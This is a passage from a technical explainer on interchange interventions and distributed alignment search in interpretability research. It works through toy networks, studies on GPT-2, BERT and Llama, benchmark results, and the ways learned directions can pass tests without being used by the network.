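| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
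|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.342 | 0.940 | 0.598 |
| (0, 1) | 0.940 | 0.598 | 1.880, true | 1.538, should be true |
| (1, 0) | 0.342 | 0 | 1.282 | 0.940 |
| (1, 1) | 1.282 | 0.940 | 2.222, true | 1.880, true |

The high-level model takes V1 from the source and V2 from the base, so it predicts "true" when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. The network agrees on fifteen of the sixteen base–source pairs, an IIA of about 94%. It disagrees when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1).

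The swap fails because the hidden layer mixes its inputs. Setting *x*1 to 1 adds 0.940 to H1 and 0.342 to H2, for a total of 1.282. Swapping H1 transfers the 0.940 but not the 0.342 in H2, and it also transfers the −0.342 that the source's *x*2 contributes to H1. The total after the swap is 1.538, and the network outputs "false".

The swap from (1, 0) into the same base succeeds only because two errors happen to cancel exactly. It too fails to transfer the 0.342 that *x*1 should add to H2. But the source's *x*2 is 0, so the transferred H1 also lacks its usual −0.342.

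In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues reject this alignment because a swap of H1 fails and exact causal abstraction allows no exceptions. The perfect probe on H1 would not have revealed the problem. Its threshold is 0.3, so it would classify V1 as true even after the failed swap, when H1 is 0.598, although the network's output is not the one that a true V1 should produce.

### The do-nothing baseline

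An IIA of 94% is less impressive given that a researcher who changed nothing would score 75%. For twelve of the sixteen pairs, the high-level model predicts that the output will stay as it was in the base run.

The four remaining pairs are the ones where the output should change. The swap of H1 succeeds on three of them. It is useful to compare this with swapping H2, or both units, as if they stood for V1:

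| Part copied from the source | All 16 pairs | 4 pairs that should change the output | 12 pairs that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| H1 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| H2 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Both units | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Swapping H2 does worse than doing nothing. Swapping both units gives the same overall score as doing nothing, because it gets three of the four changes right but also changes the output three times when it shouldn't.

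One way to correct for the baseline is to report how much of the possible improvement the swap achieves:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{15/16 - 12/16}{1 - 12/16} = 0.75$$

Another is to balance the pairs, so that the output should change in half of them. Doing nothing then scores 50%, and swapping H1 scores 87.5%, the average of 3/4 and 12/12. Swapping both units would still score 75%, so not every score above 50% is meaningful, even with balanced pairs.

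The score should include the pairs where the output should not change. When H2 stands for V2, the second input, its swap succeeds on all four pairs where the output should change, so scoring only those pairs would make H2 look like a perfect match for V2. But copying H2 from (0, 1) into the base (1, 1) turns a correct "true" into "false", even though the second input is 1 in both.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

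In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used swaps to find which parts of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. Changing "nurse" to "man" therefore multiplies the ratio by about 94. They subtract 1 so that no change counts as zero, which gives an effect of about 93.

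They then asked how much of this effect passes through particular neurons. They used the nurse sentence as the base and the man sentence as the source, and swapped neuron values at the position of the changed word. Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations gave 2,873 prompts.

In the small version of GPT-2, changing the word had an average effect of 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights. Swapping every neuron at that word has the same effect by definition. Swapping about 4% of the neurons, those with the largest individual effects, was enough to match it. More than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

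When Vig and colleagues swapped neurons one at a time, however, the separate effects added up to only 4.0. They conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which is based on a ratio. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by 50%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but their joint effect would be nearly 57 if the increases multiplied. Either way, swapping neurons one at a time would greatly underestimate their joint effect.

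For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They replaced a head's attention weights with its weights from a source sentence that had "he" in place of "she". Swapping ten of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of swapping all of them, and many of the other 134 reduced the effect. The heads' separate effects, unlike the neurons', added up to within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2 they tried.

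The study measures how strongly a component pushes the model towards one pronoun or continuation. It doesn't compare the output with a high-level model's prediction, so it provides weaker evidence about what the component represents. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender (only "nurse" is an occupation), and a swap carries over whatever else the chosen neurons encode.

### Entailment in BERT

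*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tested swaps against an explicit algorithm. The network was a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences in each example differ by one word, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. For example, "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both reverses the direction of entailment. The algorithm finds the relation between the two words, which is the hypothesised variable, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

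The 36 candidate sites were three token positions at each of BERT's twelve layers. The positions were the two differing words and a special token at the start of the input, from which BERT makes its final decision. Linear probes could read the word relation accurately at 34 of the 36 sites.

The dataset has 2,678 examples, so testing every ordered pair at one site takes about 7 million swaps. Testing every pair at all 36 sites would have taken more than 250 million, which was more than the researchers could run. They instead tried a random sample of swaps at each site, picked the most promising site (the differing word in the second sentence, at layer 3), and tested every pair there. Each swap replaced the whole activation at that position.

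They looked for subsets of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the output that the algorithm predicts. The largest had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If each swap had a 50% chance of matching the algorithm, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

A coin toss is an easy baseline to beat, because a swap that has no effect still matches the algorithm whenever the two examples have the same word relation. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted a subset only if it included pairs for which the algorithm required the output to change and BERT's output did change. But 98 examples are less than 4% of the dataset. The result shows that BERT follows the algorithm at this site for some groups of related words, which is consistent with the word "partially" in the paper's title.

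The 2021 study applied the method to harder sentences, such as "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea". A BERT model reached 88.5% on the test set, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, reached 46.3%. The high-level model works out the relation between two sentences in stages, starting from their words and combining the results into relations between phrases. Geiger and colleagues tested 14 of these intermediate relations at 11 layers of BERT, each with several candidate positions. The 154 experiments took an average of 1.15 hours each. They used 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs per site.

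This time they had a name, "impactful", for the pairs where the high-level model predicts a change in the output. A subset of examples counted only if it contained at least one such pair. This is a weak requirement, but they also reported success rates for the impactful pairs alone. For almost every intermediate relation, the algorithm matched BERT on a sizeable subset, but the subsets for the LSTM were much smaller.

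Probing and swapping again gave different results for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes could decode this relation at nearly every site, and scoring them by selectivity instead of accuracy made little difference, but swaps worked at only a few sites. The largest matching subset came from swaps at layer 4, at the adjective position in the first sentence's object.

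Both studies chose their subsets after seeing which swaps had worked, so the agreement looks better than it would on new examples. Computing IIA over all the pairs avoids this problem because it includes the failures.

### Searching for the right component

A successful swap is most persuasive when the researcher chose the component in advance. A probe's weights are fitted to the labels, but swapping a preselected neuron involves no fitting, so getting the predicted output on many balanced pairs is unlikely to be an accident. The neuron might still encode a different variable that usually agrees with the hypothesised one, so the pairs should include some for which the two variables predict different outputs.

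But researchers usually don't know which neurons hold a variable. They can test each neuron in turn, but a variable may be spread across several. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups, and a layer of 768, the size of BERT's, has more than 10²³¹. If the high-level model has two variables and each neuron can belong to the first, the second or neither, even 16 neurons allow about 43 million assignments, each requiring its own set of swaps.

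Practical searches therefore cover a small part of the possibilities. The Stanford AI Lab explainer describes the full set of alignments as "astronomically large" and recommends picking likely candidates with probes or with methods that estimate each component's contribution to the output. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues ran a brute-force search on a network trained for the matching task with two pairs of objects. The search tried groups of adjacent neurons for the two intermediate variables, and its best IIA in the first layer was 0.60. It missed a different set of neurons in the same layer that scored 0.73. Restricting the search to adjacent neurons is convenient but not very sensible, because neighbouring neurons in this kind of layer have no special connection with one another.

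A wider search also finds more false matches. Suppose a researcher tests 768 irrelevant neurons on 20 balanced pairs, and each swap gives the predicted output half the time by chance. About 16 of the neurons will score 75% or more. With 100 pairs, the chance that any of them does is roughly one in 5,000. Even with more pairs, if the researcher picks a neuron for its high score, that score will tend to overstate the neuron's effect, including when the neuron does matter. As with probes, the remedy is to choose the component on one set of pairs and report its IIA on another.

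### Why a failed swap does not rule out a variable

A failed swap is evidence that a component doesn't play a particular role, but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the variable at all. The 2020 study lists several reasons why BERT might follow the algorithm on more examples than the 98 it found. The researchers had tested only one site fully, and BERT might store the word relation in different places for different inputs. Whole activations might be too coarse a unit, and the method for finding subsets might have missed larger ones.

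The variable may also be spread across many neurons. No single neuron in the AND network holds *x*1 by itself, which is why swapping H1 fails once. On the matching task, learned directions reached an IIA of up to 1.00, while groups of neurons in the same layer reached 0.73. The groups of neurons therefore scored low because of the chosen axes.

Redundancy is another cause of failure. Suppose a different AND network keeps two copies of the first input and treats that input as true if either copy is true. Setting one copy to zero never causes an error, so ablation would suggest that the copy is useless. Swapping one copy is more informative because it can turn the first input from false to true. It can't turn the input from true to false, because the other copy is still true. The swap therefore produces two of the four expected output changes, for an IIA of 14/16. Swapping both copies gives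 16/16. Cheng and Zhang's failed single-position swaps probably had a similar cause.

In self-repair, later parts of the network compensate for some of an intervention's effect. Unlike redundant copies, this compensation appears only after the intervention. For example, a head in a later layer may contribute more when an earlier one contributes less. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to the next layer, so weakening one contribution makes the others relatively stronger. Interchange may cause less compensation than setting a component to zero, because the new value is one that the component normally takes, but compensation can still occur.

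A researcher who suspects self-repair can check whether the values of later components differ between the base run and the altered run. If they do, the researcher can repeat the swap while holding those components at their base values. If the output then changes as predicted, the swapped component does affect it, and the later components had been masking the effect.

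## Swapping along a direction found by training

When no neuron passes the interchange test, the variable may still lie along some other direction in the same layer. Researchers can swap the activation's component along any direction and leave the rest at its base value. Finding the right direction is harder, and researchers usually do it by training.

### The swap formula

Let **v** be a direction, written as a column of numbers with length one. The product **v**ᵀ**h** is the activation's component along **v**. To swap along **v**, the researcher takes away the base activation's part along **v** and puts the source's part in its place:

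$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} - (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v} + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})$$

The new activation **h**′ has the source's component along **v** and the base's components along every perpendicular direction.

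A variable with many values, such as the name of a city, may need more than one direction. The researcher then puts *k* perpendicular unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix **V**:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^\top(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})$$

Multiplying by **V**ᵀ gives the *k* components of the difference, and multiplying by **V** turns them back into a change to the whole activation. Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation as rotating the activation into a new basis, replacing *k* coordinates with the source's, and rotating back.

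The formula also covers the swaps from the previous section. It changes only the first neuron when **v** = (1, 0), and it copies the whole activation when there are as many directions as neurons in the layer. The columns must have length one, because a vector of length two would move the component four times as far as it should. The choice of *k* directions within a given subspace (the set of all their combinations) makes no difference, because **VV**ᵀ stays the same.

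### All sixteen swaps again

In the two-unit AND network, the swap of H1 failed when the base was (0, 1) and the source was (1, 1). Along **v** = (0.940, 0.342), the base activation (−0.342, 0.940) has component 0 and the source activation (0.598, 1.282) has component 1. The swap therefore adds **v** once:

(−0.342, 0.940) + (0.940, 0.342) = (0.598, 1.282)

The two units now add up to 1.880, which is above 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the high-level model predicts.

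The other fifteen swaps also succeed, so the score is 16 out of 16, compared with 15 for H1. For every input, the component along **v** is *x*1 and the perpendicular component is *x*2. A swap along **v** therefore produces the activation the network computes for the input with the source's *x*1 and the base's *x*2, and the network handles all four inputs correctly. The swap of H1 had produced the activation (0.598, 0.940), which no input produces.

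Geiger and colleagues could calculate this direction from the weights because the hidden layer only rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. Nobody can do that for a language model, where many nonlinear layers may compute a variable.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by gradient descent. It has five steps:

1. Choose a high-level model, one of its variables, a site in the network (a layer and token position) and the number of directions *k*.
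2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, swap the variable in the high-level model and record the resulting output as the target.
3. Start with a random **V** whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. Freeze the network's weights.
4. For a batch of pairs, make the swap with the current **V**, let the network finish, and compare its output with the target. Adjust **V** slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with further batches.
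5. Compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the target output a low probability:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\mathbf{V}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(\text{target}_{b,s} \mid b,\ \text{swap from } s \text{ along } \mathbf{V}\big)$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes how a small change to each entry of **V** would change the loss. Adjusting the entries freely would stretch the columns or tilt them towards one another, so the software computes **V** from unconstrained numbers, using a formula that always gives perpendicular unit vectors.

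Like a probe, DAS fits a direction to labelled data. A probe's direction is trained to predict the labelled value of the variable, while a DAS direction is trained so that swapping along it makes the network produce the labelled output.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the high-level model contributes only these target outputs to the training. Two high-level models that predict the same output for every training pair will therefore lead DAS to the same directions, however different their internal steps. Their method drops the high-level model. Instead, the researcher lists the answers that the variable can lead to and states a rule for which of them a swap should produce. The targets come from the network's own answer probabilities, including on questions it gets wrong. With the same amount of data and training, this method did about as well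 as ordinary DAS on a standard benchmark.

### Training on the AND network

In a layer of two neurons, a direction is a single angle, so it is possible to see exactly what the training does. Let the angle be 0° along H1's axis. The direction (0.940, 0.342) is then at 20°. These are the scores for swapping V1 along various directions:

| Angle of the swapped direction | Swaps that match the high-level model |
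|---|---|
| 0° (H1 alone) | 15 of 16 |
| 13.8° to 23.5° | 16 of 16 |
| 30° | 14 of 16 |
| 45° (the sum H1 + H2) | 12 of 16 |
| 90° (H2 alone) | 11 of 16 |

A perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly, because any direction up to about 6° on one side of the true one, or 3.5° on the other, also passes every test. Above 23.5°, the swap carries over enough of the source's *x*2 to turn a "true" into a "false" when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Below 13.8°, it carries over too little of the source's *x*1 when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). The passing range of almost 10° is still much narrower than the 90° range in which a probe reads V1 perfectly.

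A range of directions passes because the test only checks whether the total is above or below 1.8. If the researcher compared the totals with those for the correct inputs, only the direction at 20° would match exactly. Comparing a language model's output probabilities instead of just its top answer may narrow the candidates in the same way.

Gradient descent can't directly maximize the number of successes, because a small change in the angle usually leaves that number unchanged. Cross-entropy does change, but the angle that minimizes it may not give the most successes. Suppose the logistic function used in linear probes converts the AND network's output into a probability, with a total of 1.8 giving one half. The average cross-entropy over the sixteen pairs is then lowest at about 10°, where it is 0.377, compared with 0.384 at 20°. At 10°, the swap that failed for H1 fails again, with a total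 of about 1.74, just below 1.8. The average is still lower than at 20° because the answers on other pairs are more confident.

If the output weights and the threshold were all ten times larger, the network would make the same decisions with more extreme probabilities. The training loss would then be lowest at about 16°, which passes all sixteen tests. A DAS score slightly below 100% may therefore come from the training loss, even if a perfect direction exists.

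### Choices that affect the score

A researcher must choose the site before running DAS. Geiger and colleagues tested the variable "the first pair match" in networks trained on the matching task with two pairs of objects. In the wider of two networks, with 32 neurons per layer, DAS reached 0.99 in the first layer, 0.65 in the second and 0.50 in the third. Presumably the network has combined the two comparisons into a final answer by then and no longer represents the first one separately.

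The number of directions also matters. In the first layer of the narrower network, which has 16 neurons, the smallest subspace scored 0.85 and the largest 0.90. (All these scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.) *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that DAS does not set the number of directions, so researchers have to search over it by hand. A larger subspace usually makes a high score easier to reach, but it locates the variable less precisely and may also carry over other variables.

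*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows how many decisions go into one DAS study. The researchers trained DAS on Llama-3.1-8B for questions about months, weekdays, hours and sums. For each task, they drew 4,096 random pairs from the prompts the model answered correctly, and set 512 pairs aside for testing. They tuned the training settings on the weekday task, using eight directions at a location in layer 18 that exploratory runs had shown to be important, and reused the best settings for the other tasks. To keep training stable, they initialized the directions within the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance.

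Choosing eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space involves fitting about 32,700 free parameters, roughly nine for every training pair in this study. A good fit to the training pairs would therefore be weak evidence unless it also held on the test pairs. If the researcher also picks the best of many sites and sizes, that choice should not use the test pairs either. For this reason, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses three separate sets of pairs: one to fit the directions, one to choose among the candidates, and one to report the final score.

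Held-out pairs can differ from the training pairs a little or a lot. There are only seven weekdays, so random test pairs reuse the same names in new combinations. New words or new sentence templates make a harder test, but even these test only whether the direction works on other inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) divides the effect of a swap into a part specific to the entity in the prompt, such as a particular person, and a part that all entities share. Testing on new entities removes the specific part on average but keeps all of the shared part, including any effect that reaches the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

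### Looking inside a learned subspace

A high IIA also does not establish what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on BERT for the entailment task, with the relation between the two differing words (such as "taxi" and "car") as the hypothesised variable. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9.

They then froze the learned subspace and ran DAS again inside it, this time looking for the identity of a word, and scored 0.97 or 0.98. BERT had apparently stored both words in the subspace, which passed the first test because anything that carries both words also carries the relation between them. On the matching task, they searched inside the subspace for "the first pair match" for the identity of the first object, and scored only 0.50 or 0.51. That network seems to have stored whether the objects match in a subspace that doesn't also store which objects they were.

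Researchers don't often run this second search, although it takes little more effort than the first. Without it, they can't tell whether a score of 1.00 is for a relation or for the things it relates.

### Least squares, ridge regression and DAS

Training DAS takes many runs of the network, so getting the direction from a probe instead would be convenient. *Pretty Linear Liars*, a 2026 workshop paper by Emneby, Yocum and Allen, compares DAS with two probes that predict a number instead of a category. The first, ordinary least squares, picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. The second, ridge regression, minimises the same error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

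The difference between the two probes is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations. The components are uncorrelated, so each weight can be worked out separately. For one component with values *z* and a target *f*, both centred on zero, ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

over *n* examples. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing through by *n* gives

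$$w = \frac{\text{covariance of } z \text{ and } f}{\text{variance of } z + \lambda/n}$$

Least squares is the case λ = 0, where the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. So if activations hardly vary along a component, even an accidental covariance produces a large weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Because the sample is finite, a component unrelated to the target with a standard deviation of 0.01 will still have a covariance with it of around 0.0001. The component's variance is also 0.0001, so least squares gives it a weight of about 1. A component with a standard deviation of 1 and a real correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. With λ = 100, the unrelated component's weight falls to about 0.01, while the related one's falls only to 0.495.

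A large probe weight on a quiet component does little harm to prediction, because it multiplies values close to zero. But it can completely change the probe's direction, and a swap depends on that direction. In a layer with thousands of quiet components, the least-squares direction may have almost no overlap with anything the network uses.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One is a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. The target is the probability of each state, as tracked by an ideal observer. The other is Llama-2-7B, where the target is a person's year of birth. They gave Llama 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and swapped the activation at the last token of the name, at layer 8, along a single direction. They computed the average decade, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next digit. The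 intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this average and the decade in which the source person was born.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
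| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predict best but give the worst intervention results. On Llama, their intervention loss is 13.7, the same as leaving the base run unchanged. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26.3° between the ridge and DAS directions is quite close, while an angle of 84.7° is nearly as bad as chance.

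To test whether the components that a least-squares direction weights most contain a useful direction, the researchers ran DAS on Llama within the top 100. DAS found no direction there that affected the output. Ridge regression also didn't simply favor high-variance components, since it gave little weight to the first principal component, whose variance is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

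Testing the probes on held-out data would have exposed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not on the small transformer. On that model, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet steering with it still had almost no effect.

The agreement between ridge and DAS is less independent than it looks, because the researchers fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different penalties λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. They point out that all the candidate directions had been fitted for prediction, so it is informative that one of them came so close to DAS. But a researcher who skips the interventions can't know which penalty to use. Prediction error only gets worse as λ grows, so it can't guide the choice.

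Even the best directions gave only partial control. An intervention loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without intervention. The results cover one language model and one property, and the main figures come from the data the researchers used for fitting. The derivation applies to numerical targets, while most probes predict categories. It proves that least squares can fail, but not that ridge regression will find a direction the network uses.

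### A benchmark for finding variables

Individual studies use different tasks, sites and scores, so it is hard to tell whether learned directions generally work better than fixed axes. *CausalGym* (2024) was an early attempt at a common test. It scored methods by how strongly their interventions changed language models' behaviour on linguistic tasks. DAS did very well. The benchmark also adapted control tasks from probing to compare the methods more fairly.

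Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two parts tests methods for locating a variable. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and there are five tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the colour. The variable is either the position of the right option or its letter.
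- ARC, a set of school science questions in the same format, with the same two variables.
- Two-digit addition. The variable is whether the model has to carry a one.
- RAVEL, which asks for the country, continent or language of a city. Each of these is a variable.
- Sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The variables are which name is repeated and where it stands.

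The pairs have to separate variables that usually go together. In Muratore and Mathis's example for the multiple-choice task, the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question uses K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping the position should make the model answer A, the fourth letter in the base question, whereas swapping the letter would make it answer D. For RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another one, so the answer should change in half of the cases.

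The benchmark compares DAS with three kinds of fixed axis: neurons, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features. A training procedure chooses which of the fixed axes to swap, using the same target outputs as DAS. Only the axes are independent of the variable, and the selection is not. The table gives the IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the swap replaces | Position of the answer, colours (Gemma-2) | Position of the answer, ARC (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carry (Llama-3.1) |
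|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average score over layers in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and variable in *MIB*. The exception was the carry in Gemma-2, where every method was at chance. DAS's lead is not surprising, because DAS is the only method that may construct its axes to suit the variable. It does suggest that the variables in these tasks are usually better described by mixtures of neurons than by individual ones. Still, neurons did better than one might have expected. Autoencoder features gave no general improvement over them, although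 researchers had hoped that these features would correspond more closely to concepts.

Scores at the best layer can lead to a different conclusion from average scores. For the letter of the answer on the colour questions, copying Gemma-2's whole activation scored 100% at the best layer, and DAS scored 97%. Close to the output, the activation at the last token holds little relevant information besides the answer, so copying all of it works perfectly but doesn't show where within the activation the answer is.

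The carry is the clearest failure. Adding the units produces a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 42 into 32. Llama-3.1's output matched the high-level model's prediction in at most 65% of cases. Llama-3.1 may not compute a carry at all, or it may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) had even less success with two versions of another model. The researchers used a variant of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. It selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions in both versions, and produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out pairs. These results at least show that gradient descent doesn't always find a swap that produces the desired output, even with thousands of dimensions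 to choose from.

Later methods have improved on the benchmark's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial gains from methods that use nonlinear functions in training. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the local geometry of different regions. Its method consistently beat the benchmark's unsupervised methods and was often competitive with DAS. Muratore and Mathis deliberately use only linear maps, because a successful swap is weaker evidence when the map can take any form.

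### The cost of trying every site

DAS searches for directions within one site, so a researcher who doesn't know where the variable is has to repeat the training for each layer, token position and number of directions. Geiger and colleagues needed about 8 minutes for a single layer on the matching task and 18 minutes for BERT. Chang and colleagues needed eight and a half hours to cover 26 layers of Gemma-2 at the last token on the colour questions.

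Their method, PLOT, reduces the amount of training by comparing effects before training any directions. Over a set of base and source pairs, they swap each variable in the high-level model and record how the output changes. They do the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a whole layer. Swapping a site that holds the variable should change the output on the same pairs and in the same way. They then match variables to sites using optimal transport, a mathematical technique that here makes the total difference between the matched effects as small as possible. DAS runs only at the sites that match best.

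On the colour questions, the shortcut reduced the running time from 510 minutes to 25, while the average IIA on test pairs fell only from 0.896 to 0.875. Nearly all of the loss came from the score for the answer's position, which fell from 0.922 to 0.881. On a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, the shortcut scored 0.991, the same as full DAS, and took 15 seconds instead of 55.

PLOT can also swap a weighted selection of neurons or principal components instead of using learned directions. For the letter of the answer, principal components chosen this way scored 0.958, compared with 0.870 for full DAS. On the matching task, individual neurons scored 0.993 and DAS 0.997. Geiger and colleagues had found no group of neurons that scored above 0.73 on a similar network. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Chang and colleagues trained their own network and could vary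 the strength of each neuron's swap. But DAS may have outperformed neurons in the original experiments partly because the search for the right neurons was poor.

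## How a learned direction can pass without being used

A direction found by training can score well, even on held-out pairs, when the network doesn't use it. To pass an interchange test, a direction needs two properties. Activations from different source inputs must differ along it, and moving an activation along it must change the output in the predicted way. In the AND network, the direction (0.940, 0.342) has both properties because the network carries *x*1 along it. But training can also find a direction that gets the first property from one part of the activation and the second from an unrelated part. Swapping along this direction connects the two parts and produces the predicted output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

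### Searching in a very wide layer

Wide layers make such combinations easier to find. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues tested this by running the search on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any task, so a score above the baseline has to come from the search and whatever information the random weights preserve. The IIA rose once they made the hidden layer very large.

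Part of the reason is simple counting. For *N* activations in *d* dimensions, in general position (in a plane, this means no three on a line), the number of labellings that some linear probe can match is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With *N* = 4 and *d* = 2, as in the AND network, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When *N* is at most *d* + 1, it gives 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings. So in a layer with 999 neurons, for every labelling of 1,000 inputs, some direction separates them accordingly, whatever the labels mean.

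Testing on held-out inputs can reveal that a direction only fits chance patterns in the training set, but it can't catch every false match, because a wide random layer also preserves real information about its inputs. If each neuron computes a random nonlinear function of the input, a weighted sum of enough neurons can approximate XOR, or "the first pair match", on new inputs too. A DAS study is therefore worth repeating on an untrained network of the same width. The trained networks in which Geiger and colleagues found scores near 1.00 had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so their control does not undermine those scores.

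Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured ordinary overfitting in GPT-2. They trained a DAS direction at each layer on sentences with only two names and one template, then tested each direction on many names and templates. The directions had a much larger effect on the training sentences than on the test sentences, so the small dataset inflated the scores. But in layers where DAS found little with the full dataset, it also found little with the small one.

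### A toy network with a dormant unit

The same paper mainly argues about a problem that more data cannot solve. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a network that copies a number *x* from its input to its output. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit has zero weight and the second is always zero, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

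Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping along different directions gives these results:

| Direction | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between them gives exactly the source's output. The base activation has component 1/√2 along this direction and the source activation has 5/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 along it, or (2, 2, 0). The output layer gives the first unit a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5.

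The same thing happens for any base *x* and source *x*′:

$$2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

The IIA is therefore 100% on every possible pair, so testing on held-out pairs can't expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. They call the second dormant, because it doesn't vary on real inputs but would affect the output if it were changed. The intervention gets the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected direction and its effect on the output from the dormant one.

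Training tends to find a direction that mixes the disconnected and dormant axes equally. If a direction makes an angle α with the disconnected axis, a swap moves the dormant unit by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs. This product is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. The dormant unit has an output weight of 2, so the swap changes the output by the full difference.

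### Dormant directions in GPT-2

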